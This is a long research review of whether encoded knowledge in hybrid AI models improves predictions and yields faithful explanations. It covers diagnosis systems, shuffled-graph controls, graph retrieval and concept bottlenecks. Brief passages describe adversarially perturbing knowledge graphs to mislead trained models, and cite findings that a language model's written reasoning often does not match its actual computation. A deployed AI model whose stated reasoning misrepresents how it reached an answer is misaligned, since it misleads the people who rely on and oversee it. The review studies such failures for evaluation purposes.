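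Medical diagnosis is a current test of this view. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. The physicians were generalists, but specialists or teams normally handle such cases. The cases were also simulations in which the system or physician started with a short summary and had to ask for each further finding.

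*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, that has no knowledge graph. A single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others for consistency. Nori and colleagues contrast MAI-DxO with older diagnostic systems, which reached expert level in a few fields but spread slowly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases. That history fits Sutton's account well.

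But the five roles are hand-built. Physicians helped design the roles, which contain knowledge of how to investigate a case but not of particular diseases. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used alone, proposed a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered brain scans and gave the wrong diagnosis. With the five roles, the same model generated a question about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and gave the correct diagnosis.

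The results with and without the roles show how much this structure contributes. The o3 figures come from Nori and colleagues, and the others come from *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the 2026 study.

| Language model | Alone | With the five roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |
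| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |

The first three rows fit Sutton's pattern, since the roles added about 23 points to the weakest model and only 3 or 4 to the stronger ones. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit, because it is newer than GPT-5 but did worse alone and gained about 15 points from the roles. But on ordinary emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without them. Most of the system's accuracy therefore comes from general learning, though the hand-built procedure still helps with hard cases. The study compared the system only with physicians and with language models working alone, so it can't show whether a medical knowledge graph would have improved the system further.

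Supporters of hybrids can also reply that Sutton's examples concern performance, and that a more accurate model may be no easier to understand. The five simulated doctors in MAI-DxO produce a readable debate, but research cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has found that a language model's written reasoning often doesn't match its computation. Pearl's argument also implies that scale has limits, since more hospital records would not reveal what happens to asthmatics without intensive care. Sutton could answer that a general learner can run experiments, but a hospital would not permit an experiment that withheld intensive care from asthmatics.

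If Sutton's pattern holds, hand-built knowledge should help less as the underlying models improve, and eventually become a handicap. Researchers can check this by running successive models with and without the same added structure. They can also shuffle the knowledge to test whether its content matters. El Khatib and Difallah's question-answering results are mixed. GPT-5.5 gained much less from their graph method than GPT-4 did on the harder questions, but about as much on the simpler ones.

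## Whether the encoded knowledge improves predictions

Researchers who add a knowledge graph to a model usually compare it with the same model without the graph. A gain is weak evidence that the facts helped, because it can have other causes. A network wired by biological pathways has far fewer weights than a fully connected one, so it is less likely to fit noise in a small dataset. A graph can also carry information apart from its individual facts. For example, a gene with many links is often one that scientists have studied heavily because it matters in disease. Designers also tend to tune their new system more carefully than the model they compare it with.

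A randomised control keeps most of these side effects and removes the facts. One way to do this is to swap the ends of links. (Asthma, affects, lungs) and (eczema, affects, skin) become (asthma, affects, skin) and (eczema, affects, lungs). After many swaps, every entity has as many links as before, but most of the links are false. Researchers then train the same system on the shuffled graph and split the gain into two parts:

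real − plain = (real − shuffled) + (shuffled − plain).

Suppose the plain model is right 80% of the time, the model with the real graph 86%, and the model with a shuffled graph 85%. Only 1 of the 6 points gained comes from the facts being correct. The plain model's score is also necessary. If the shuffled version scored 75%, the 11-point gap between the real and shuffled graphs would overstate the benefit, because the false facts would have made the model worse than having no graph.

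### Shuffled pathways

The original results for P-NET, the prostate cancer network, did not show whether its predictions benefited from the encoded biology or only from the sparse wiring. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) ran a control experiment to separate the two explanations, using P-NET and 14 other published pathway networks. The tasks included predicting cancer survival, Alzheimer's disease and drug sensitivity.

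The team replaced each network's connections with random ones but kept the number of connections per neuron. For methods that used pathways to arrange the input data, they filled each pathway with the same number of random genes. They trained the original and randomized versions on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

The real pathways never did significantly better, and in three networks (PathDNN, DeepKEGG and MPVNN) they did significantly worse. The rows below use different measures, but 1 is the best possible score in each.

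| Network | Task | Real pathways | Shuffled pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | State of prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | 0.632 | 0.645 |

P-NET has a range because Caranzano and colleagues shuffled its gene-to-pathway links, its links between pathways, and both together. The significant differences are small, so the main finding is that shuffling did not harm predictions. Poorly chosen settings for the real pathways are unlikely to explain this, since the shuffled networks reused settings that had been chosen for the real ones. For five of the networks, the team also tried 30 different shuffles, with similar results. They then varied how many connections the random networks had, and the number found in the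 real pathways was never better than the best alternative.

The experiment could still have missed a small benefit. P-NET's score varied by about 0.02 between splits, more than the difference between its real and shuffled versions. The team also didn't repeat the comparison with progressively fewer patients, even though P-NET's designers had found its advantage over a fully connected network mainly in small training sets.

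Shuffling also made little difference to which genes the networks ranked as important. Of the 100 features that DeepKEGG ranked highest, 21 were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 for its shuffled version. Both versions receive the same gene data, so both can identify important genes. Finding known cancer genes is therefore little evidence that a network's pathways helped.

*KnowsTFM* (2026) reports a similar result for small models that make predictions from tables. Across 42 biological datasets, tuning a model with a knowledge graph worked better than ordinary tuning, but no better than tuning with a random graph of the same density. *KnowsTFM* cautions that another program had already picked the most informative features before the graph was used. The random-graph control therefore tests only the links between features, and knowledge could still help in choosing which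 features to link.

### Altering the graph after training

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained question-answering and recommendation systems on the true graph, froze them, and then altered the graph. This tests whether a trained model relies on the facts in the graph. It differs from training on a shuffled graph because a frozen model cannot adapt to the change.

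The question-answering systems used ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as where children are usually found. In separate tests, the team swapped the relations of links, redirected links to other entities, and deleted all but ten links. The scores for the two question sets (CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA) are percentages of correct answers. The scores for music (Last.FM) and films (MovieLens) are the chance that the system ranks an item the user chose above another item.

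| System and data | No graph | True graph | Relations swapped | Links redirected | Nearly all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | 62.0 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| KGCN, Last.FM | 50.8 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
| RippleNet, MovieLens | 91.3 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 90.2 |

The graph seemed to add 6 points on OpenBookQA, but deleting almost the entire graph removed little of that gain. The facts may have helped during training, but the trained model hardly used them. On CommonsenseQA, the same deletion eliminated the gain. The graph's content may have mattered more there because the CommonsenseQA questions were built from ConceptNet.

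The recommenders didn't need correct relation labels to perform well. If someone swapped "directed by" and "stars" throughout the film graph, RippleNet would probably recommend the same films, but the paths it displayed would give false reasons. RippleNet did need most links to connect the right entities, whereas KGCN performed equally well with redirected links.

Raman and colleagues also trained a program to make the graph's facts as implausible as possible while preserving accuracy. With the resulting graph, MHGRN still answered 55.5% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, more than with any of the simple changes. This shows that a nonsensical graph can be useful to a model, but not that most are, because the program searched specifically for changes that preserved accuracy.

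Later shuffling experiments have given mixed results. *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a graph neural network that predicts how drugs change gene activity in cells. Shuffling the links reduced its score from 0.708 to 0.537, which was worse than simpler networks without the graph. The links clearly mattered, but part of the drop reflects harm from the false links that shuffling created. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026), language models used a graph to propose scientific hypotheses. Shuffling the graph's structure significantly changed all five quality measures for Mistral-7B, two for Gemini 2.5 Flash and none for Llama-3.1-70B.

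### A game in which the facts mattered

The clearest benefit from correct facts comes from a simple computer game. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. A small graph contained the necessary facts, such as (key, opens, door). One version of the agent used the graph to block pointless actions, such as trying to open something that isn't a door. Another got small extra rewards for progress, as defined by the graph, such as carrying the key.

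Syed scored each agent from 0 to 1 by how quickly it learned, and averaged over 30 training runs:

| Use of the graph | No graph | Real graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Extra rewards | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Most or all of the gain disappeared with the shuffled graph, so in this case the gain depended on correct facts. The graph made little difference in two games without keys or doors, but it helped in harder games where agents without it almost never succeeded.

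False facts did much more damage when the graph blocked actions than when it provided extra rewards. After Syed corrupted the three key facts, the blocking rule prevented 82% of the necessary key and door actions in a test with random moves, and the agents never learned the task. Agents given extra rewards based on the same false facts did about as well as agents without a graph. The mathematical reason is that, in theory, these rewards can't change which strategy is best. The extra reward for a step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores the progress made in a situation, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is a discount slightly below 1, so an agent that picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again gains nothing overall. The rewards can still slow learning, and a simpler learning program did worse with them even when the facts were correct.

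The game favours knowledge graphs, because Syed chose facts that solve the task and wrote code that reads exactly those facts. He also tried a medical graph with 736 relations on records from 16,912 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The graph made no measurable difference to the estimated value of the learned treatment policy. Only three of the five most important concepts had any links in the graph, so it may have lacked the relevant facts.

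### One disease model, two questions

Causal knowledge can also improve predictions by changing how a program uses an existing model. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) tested this in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, using a disease model that linked risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms. Such a model is usually used to rank diseases by how probable they are given the patient's findings. The team instead ranked each disease by how many of the patient's symptoms would be expected to disappear if a doctor cured it.

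Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, but it probably didn't cause these symptoms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 50% chance of having emphysema and that curing it would remove 0.2 symptoms on average. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Her chance of having angina is only 30%, but curing it would remove two symptoms, so it scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and ranks first.

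On 1,671 written cases, ranking diseases by probability was right 72.5% of the time, and ranking them counterfactually was right 77.3%. The 44 doctors in the study averaged 71.4%. The probability ranking placed in the top 48% of the doctors and the counterfactual ranking in the top 25%. Both methods used the same disease model, so extra data or a different structure can't explain the difference between them. But the cases may have suited the counterfactual method, because each described a disease together with the symptoms it caused. The study also doesn't show how much the model's particular links contributed. Testing that would require a comparison with a version whose links were shuffled.

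### Rules that overrule an uncertain model

*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) combines opaque classifiers with readable rules. A program called FOLD-R++ learns the rules, which can have exceptions, from the training data. One of its rules for heart disease in effect classifies a patient as healthy if a heart scan is normal and the maximum heart rate is above 71, unless one of several exceptions applies. The hybrid keeps the classifier's prediction if the classifier's confidence is above 0.6, and otherwise uses the rules.

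On a dataset about where proteins end up in *E. coli* bacteria, this raised the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, from 57.1% to 87.5%. But the rules alone were more accurate than the combination, at 95.2%. The table gives average accuracy over ten splits of the data.

| Dataset and classifier | Classifier alone | Rules alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, support vector machine | 57.1% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
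| Heart disease, support vector machine | 63.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| Kidney disease, support vector machine | 91.4% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Autism screening, random forest | 97.4% | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 96.4% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, became significantly less accurate on the last two datasets because the rules overrode some correct predictions. The kidney disease results are the strongest evidence for the hybrid, which beat both of its parts even though the rules did poorly by themselves.

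None of these gains comes from outside medical knowledge, since FOLD-R++ learned its rules from the same data as the classifiers. One *E. coli* rule excludes a single protein by name, which looks more like memorising an example than learning biology. The results support letting a second model decide uncertain cases, and a readable model is a sensible choice for this, but they provide no evidence about whether encoded expert knowledge improves predictions.

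### Graph retrieval against plain retrieval

A language model can answer questions using passages that a search finds by wording and meaning, or using a graph built from the same texts. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using the same documents and language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared them on old novels and medical guidelines, with questions sorted by difficulty. Scores range from 0 to 100.

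| Study and questions | Plain retrieval | Best graph method |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, single facts | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Han and colleagues, several linked facts (HotpotQA) | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| Han and colleagues, several linked facts (MultiHop-RAG) | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| Xiang and colleagues, single facts in novels | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Xiang and colleagues, complex reasoning about novels | 42.9 | 53.4 |
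| Xiang and colleagues, single facts in medicine | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Xiang and colleagues, complex reasoning in medicine | 58.6 | 62.0 |

Graphs helped with questions that required several linked facts but made little difference for those that required only one. The table somewhat overstates the benefit because each row shows only the best of several graph methods, and some of the others did worse than plain retrieval. Xiang and colleagues also based their questions on relations extracted from the texts, which may favour methods that extract relations too.

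In most rows, the best method was HippoRAG2, which uses a graph to find passages but then gives the language model the original text. In Han and colleagues' tests, supplying only triples scored 25.0 on HotpotQA, less than half the score of plain retrieval, partly because only about 66% of the answers appeared in the extracted graph. Plain retrieval correctly identified 96% of the questions that had no answer in the documents, and the two methods based on triples did slightly better, with 97% and 99%. The other graph methods did worse, with 86% for HippoRAG2 and 19% for a method that searches summaries of the whole collection.

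Xiang and colleagues found that plain retrieval used about 900 tokens per question, HippoRAG2 used 1,000, and the whole-collection search in Microsoft's GraphRAG used 331,000.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger but less reliable gains. Graphs added 27 points on average on questions that require linking several facts, but plain retrieval had to search all of Wikipedia, while the graph methods searched only passages supplied with the questions. On HotpotQA the gain was almost 28 points, compared with 3 when Han and colleagues gave both methods the same texts. The unequal search probably accounts for most of that difference. The study also let language models search repeatedly, to test whether a good search agent needs a graph, but those comparisons have the same flaw.

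Language models that judge answers can distort results too. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* that the judge preferred longer answers and the answer shown first. When they compared LightRAG, a graph method, with itself, changing the order could shift the win rate by more than 30 points. LightRAG had originally beaten plain retrieval in 72% of comparisons. After the team presented the answers in both orders, matched their lengths and repeated the test, plain retrieval won slightly more often.

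Choosing the right part of a graph seems to matter most for linked facts as well. *KARMA* (2026) uses paths from a biomedical graph to improve a language model's answers. With carefully selected paths, the model answered 59.3% of questions correctly on average across five tests, compared with 42.8% with random paths from the same graph. The gain was 27 points on a test that requires chains of facts, but only 6 on one that often requires simple look-up. Because the random paths were also true, these gains reflect the relevance of the selected facts rather than their correctness.

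### When the gains hold

The evidence that encoded knowledge improves predictions is strongest for questions that require several linked facts. Graphs raised scores on these questions even when the method without a graph had the same texts. In Syed's game, the gain depended on the facts being correct.

The evidence that graphs help when data are scarce is weaker. Raman and colleagues gave their recommenders only 20% or 40% of the usual training data, and graphs added about 5 or 6 points. KGCN kept nearly all of that gain when its links led to the wrong entities, so a graph can help with scarce data for reasons other than the facts it encodes. The best evidence that graphs help with unseen cases is TxGNN's large advantage on diseases without known drugs. But the comparison was with different models, not with TxGNN trained on a shuffled graph.

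One experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train TxGNN without the biological links, with the real links, and with many shuffled versions of them, tuning each version equally. They would leave the known treatments unshuffled, since those are the answers the model learns from. They would then repeat the comparison with progressively less training data and with whole groups of diseases held out. If the biology helps where data are scarce, the real graph's advantage over the shuffled ones should grow as the number of known treatments falls. If the real and shuffled graphs perform equally well and both beat the version without links, the benefit comes from having a graph of that shape, whether or not its links are real.

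## Whether the explanation gives the model's actual reasons

An accurate hybrid model can still give false reasons for its outputs, as the recommender RippleNet would if someone swapped the relations in its film graph. So researchers have to test faithfulness separately from accuracy, and the right test depends on how the explanation could be wrong.

### Concepts with the wrong names

In many hybrids, known as neuro-symbolic predictors, a neural network recognises concepts in an image, and fixed logical rules compute the output from those concepts. People usually label only the outputs in the training data, because labelling every concept is expensive. They expect training with the rules to give each concept its intended meaning.

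Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain why this can fail. Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A network that confuses the two still stops exactly when it should:

| In the image | Correct network's concepts | Confused network's concepts | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
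| Red light only | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |
| Neither | neither | neither | go |

Training changes the network only when an output is wrong, and the confused network's outputs are all correct, so training never corrects it. The labels and the rule are also correct, and more photographs wouldn't help because the table already covers every combination. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

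When the confused network stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light was red. The trace of the steps is accurate, because the calculation did use the concept called "red light", and only the name is wrong. The wrong name can mislead a passenger, and it becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts. For example, if a new rule let an ambulance pass red lights during an emergency, the network would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road.

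Researchers can count the possible shortcuts before training anything. Let g be a true combination of concepts, α a way of reading each combination as some combination, and β the rule. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1,

where the 1 is the correct reading. In the driving example, the network has to read "neither" as "neither", but it can read each of the other three combinations as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

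A second task reduces the number of shortcuts. If the car must also sound its horn whenever there is a pedestrian, only 3 remain, and all of them involve confusing "pedestrian only" with "both". No shortcuts remain if the network is restricted so that its "pedestrian" output can depend only on pedestrians and its "red light" output only on lights. This restriction is easy to impose when the concepts come in separate images, but much harder when they share a photograph.

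Shortcuts appear regularly in experiments. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used three well-known methods to train networks to add two handwritten digits, with every possible pair of digits included. Depending on the method, between 83% and 100% of the networks that learned the task almost perfectly had learned a shortcut. None had learned one when the design forced the network to read each digit separately.

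Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data covered few combinations. In one test, the team used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. In another, they used a few pairs of small digits and asked for the sum, the product or both. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for recognising the digits.

| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
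|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 16 pairs, with digit labels and a term that favours using all digits equally | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Small digits, sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small digits, sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

In the first row, the networks scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but misread nearly every digit. Digit labels alone raised the digit score of Semantic Loss to 21.5 but left the other two methods below 1. Adding the second term helped those two far more than it helped Semantic Loss, probably because the separate neural layer that Semantic Loss uses to predict sums gives it extra flexibility.

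The team also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for actions but only 39.4 for concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Labelling concepts, the most dependable remedy, therefore reduces accuracy somewhat and takes a great deal of work. It also depends on the quality of the labels. For left turns, many labels were wrong and the concept predictions stayed poor.

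A less demanding approach is to accept the ambiguity and report it. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes models that assign low confidence to any concept the training data can't determine. Such a model might give "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability but still identify green lights with high confidence. Its explanation is less informative, but a user can tell which part not to rely on.

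### Information hidden in a concept's score

Concept bottleneck models have labels for their concepts, which prevents most shortcuts. Their weakness is that they usually pass on graded scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose two species of bird both have red wings, and the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.91 for the first species and 0.97 for the second. The rest of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. Someone reading the explanation sees red wings in both cases and can't tell how the model told them apart.

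This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with demonstrating it for graded scores, gives a condition for leakage about the label:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another, Y is the label, C is the true concept and Ĉ is the model's score for it. In the example, the true concept reveals nothing about which of the two species is in the picture, but the score does. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

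*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) detects leakage from accuracy alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 86%, the extra 6 points must come from something besides the concepts. The paper also explains why correcting a leaky model's concepts can make its predictions worse. Replacing 0.91 with exactly 1 gives the right answer about the wings but deletes the hidden signal that the prediction depended on. A similar problem could explain why Koh and colleagues' corrections slightly increased the error when training put little weight on the concepts.

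A low leakage score does not always mean that a model uses its concepts to make predictions, though. *Measuring What Matters* measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept revealed about the label than the true concept did. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and a version that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image without using its concepts.

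Rounding every score to yes or no before passing it on is the obvious remedy, but it also removes useful information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks and warns that doing the opposite, giving each concept a whole embedding, tends to increase leakage. A model restricted to a list of concepts will be less accurate if the list leaves out something that matters, so designers often add a bypass around the bottleneck. The explanation should mention the bypass, since part of the prediction came through it.

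Keeping the concepts separate inside the network doesn't solve the problem either. Rountree and colleagues tested a method called iVAE on their aircraft task. It got a perfect score for storing each concept in its own part of the representation, but the concepts that were present accounted for only 47.6% of the effect on the output.

### Explanations that change with retraining

The units of an ontology-wired network have fixed names, so it seems natural to ask which were most important. The answer can depend on chance. Suppose two pathways, a and b, always have the same activity in the data, and the correct output equals that activity. The network computes

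output = w₁a + w₂b,

and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits equally well. One training run may end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the next with 0.1 and 0.9. Both networks make the same predictions, but a researcher would call a different pathway important in each.

In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained P-NET, the prostate cancer network, repeatedly from different random starting weights and found that the importance of its nodes varied between runs. They also found that the network's structure biased the importance scores. To measure this bias, they used artificial control inputs in which every gene predicted the outcome equally well, so any difference in importance had to come from the structure, such as how many links a node had.

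They recommend training the model many times and comparing each node's scores with its scores on control data. A pathway would count as important only if it consistently ranked high, and higher than its position in the network alone would explain. P-NET's designers had already adjusted for nodes with unusually many links, but a control can also reveal biases that nobody anticipated.

An unstable score can still be faithful. In the two-pathway example, each explanation is true of its own network but becomes false when someone presents it as a finding about cancer, which is what people usually want from such a network.

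### Methods that can explain anything

Causal abstraction compares a network with a causal model by swapping internal states between runs on different inputs. The result depends on how freely researchers may match the causal model's variables to the network's activations. For example, if the activations of the network that adds three numbers still contain all three inputs in some form, a sufficiently complex mapping could extract them, add them, and convert the result back into activations that lead to the right output. The test would then reveal little about the network, because the mapping would contain the algorithm.

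Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also tested models with random weights, which couldn't do the language task they were given, and still found mappings that passed every exchange. A match is therefore informative only if the researchers restricted the mapping, for instance to a linear one, and had reason to believe the network stores its variables in that form.

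*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as one case of a wider problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods have produced similar results. For example, some saliency maps still look convincing when the network's weights are random.

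The paper's remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to many networks with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

With 100 random networks, of which 3 match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The paper applied this test to BERT, using a simple classifier to read a property from each layer's activations. When the property was whether a film review was positive, the classifier did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer did it do significantly better than on the same layer of random networks. For parts of speech, it did significantly better than on random networks only in the middle layers. Random networks do well because they still pass on information about which words are in the text. A layer that does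 not do significantly better than its random counterparts may still contain the information, but training need not have put it there.

Beating a random network is a low bar, and the paper goes further by treating an explanation as an estimate. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error. The average error of an explanation e is

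L(e) = E[ D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) ],

where q is a randomly chosen question and D is the error measure. If two incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, the evidence can't decide between them and the researcher should report both. Harder questions can break such ties, as a better choice of inputs did in the adding example, whereas more data on the same questions can't.

One could object that this demands too much of exploratory work. According to the paper, however, its framework isn't meant for generating hypotheses or for studying what users understand. Using P-NET to pick out *MDM4* for laboratory tests would count as generating a hypothesis and so be exempt.

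### Deleting the facts behind a predicted link

Knowledge graphs allow a more direct test. Suppose an embedding model predicts that insulin treats diabetes, and an explanation cites two facts from the graph. If we delete those facts and train the model again, the prediction should get worse. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, bring many existing methods under this idea. They look for the smallest set of facts whose removal has the largest effect, measured as

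effect = rank of the prediction after retraining − rank before.

If removing one fact moves a prediction from first place to 16th and removing two moves it to 31st, neither explanation is simply better. The two-fact explanation has a larger effect, but it is longer.

Retraining for every candidate explanation would take far too long, so methods estimate the effect. Kelpie, published by Rossi and colleagues in 2022, works in three steps:

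1. Collect the facts that mention insulin and keep the 10 to 30 that lie closest to diabetes in the graph.
2. Remove a fact and relearn only the embeddings connected to insulin, with everything else frozen. Record how far the prediction falls.
3. If no single fact has enough effect, try sets of two, three and finally four.

To check the estimates, Lonardi and colleagues then took 50 predictions that an embedding model called ComplEx had ranked first, deleted the facts each method cited, and retrained the model.

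| Method | Facts cited per prediction | Predictions still ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72% |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 78% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% |
| AnyBURL explainer | 1 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% |

Even with Kelpie, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first without the facts that supposedly explained them. The team also deleted the facts for all 50 predictions at once, so some predictions may have dropped because of facts cited for others, which would make the explanations look more accurate than they are. A comparison with random deletions would show how much of the effect came from removing the right facts.

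AnyBURL's rules are completely faithful to AnyBURL's own predictions, but when they were used to explain a different model, they usually cited facts that the model didn't need for its prediction. A readable rule and an embedding model can give the same prediction for different reasons.

A fact may have contributed to a prediction even if deleting it leaves the prediction unchanged. For example, a graph may contain two separate paths from insulin to diabetes, each strong enough to support the prediction, so removing one changes nothing. The opposite test is to train on the cited facts alone and check whether the model makes the same prediction, but an embedding model learns almost nothing from two or three facts. Kelpie instead attaches the facts to other entities and checks whether the model then makes the same prediction for them. Lonardi and colleagues show how this can go wrong when explaining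 why Paris is a city in Europe. The natural explanation runs from Paris to Île-de-France, to France, to Europe, but Kelpie considers only facts that mention Paris, so it would return just the first step.

Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026), in *Hakken*, apply both tests to a system that predicts undiscovered relationships in biology. They trained a smaller network to imitate the predictor's scores, and they test each path by adding it to or removing it from that network's input graph. The results are therefore true of the smaller network but only approximately true of the original predictor, which is Rudin's objection to explanation models. The original predictor also uses a language model to read sentences from research papers, and a path through the graph can't include those sentences. Laboratory experiments confirmed two of the three predictions tested, including an interaction between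 the genes *TP53* and *BAMBI*, but as with *MDM4*, they didn't test the explanations.

TxGNN's explainer did better on its own test, but that test only blocked messages in the trained model, which is a smaller change than deleting facts and retraining the model.

### Comparing explanations with known effects

For text, people can write the counterfactual by hand. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this in *CEBaB*, a collection of short restaurant reviews. Writers edited each review to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, and left the rest alone. The difference between a model's outputs on the two versions is the true effect of that change. Suppose a model's probability that a review is positive falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the food changes from good to bad. The true effect is −0.5, so an explanation method that estimated −0.2 would be off by 0.3.

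This test checks an explanation against the model's own behaviour, whereas most tests of faithfulness use a measure that supporters of another method could dispute. The result still depends on how the reviews are edited, because a writer who makes the food sound worse may also make the whole review sound angrier.

Later work used such pairs to build explanations as well as to grade them. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to match the original's outputs on real reviews and, after exchanging internal states, on the edited ones. The best of these models predicted about as well as the original and so could replace it, which would remove the need to explain one model with another. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023)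 used a language model to write the edits. This makes the test much easier to extend to new subjects, but someone still needs to check that each edit changed only the intended concept.

We can test a language model that answers from a knowledge graph in the same way, by changing the displayed path and checking whether the answer changes. If the path in the baseball example ended at Roger Dean Stadium and the model still answered Busch Stadium, the answer must have come from something other than that path. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on ordinary written reasoning, without a graph. They inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and had it continue to an answer. The answer usually changed on some tasks but rarely on others. Limiting the displayed path to the graph doesn't ensure that the answer depends on that path.

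### Which designs pass

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "By design" means the explanation is the calculation, so no experiment is needed.

| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, explaining its own predictions | Does the displayed rule produce the score? | Passes by design |
| Program that follows a predicted chain of relations | Does the answer come from the path? | Passes by design |
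| Fixed rules over concepts without concept labels | Do the concepts match their names? | Often fails; extra tasks, concept labels or separate inputs can help |
| Concept bottleneck with graded scores | Do the scores carry only the concepts? | Usually fails to some degree |
| CCW-Net | Do the concepts that are present drive the output? | Mostly passes, at about 90% or more of the effect |
| P-NET | Do the same nodes matter after retraining? | Fails without repeated runs and controls |
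| Causal abstraction with unrestricted mappings | Does the method reject random networks? | Fails |
| TxGNN's explainer | Do the selected links preserve performance? | Passes on average |
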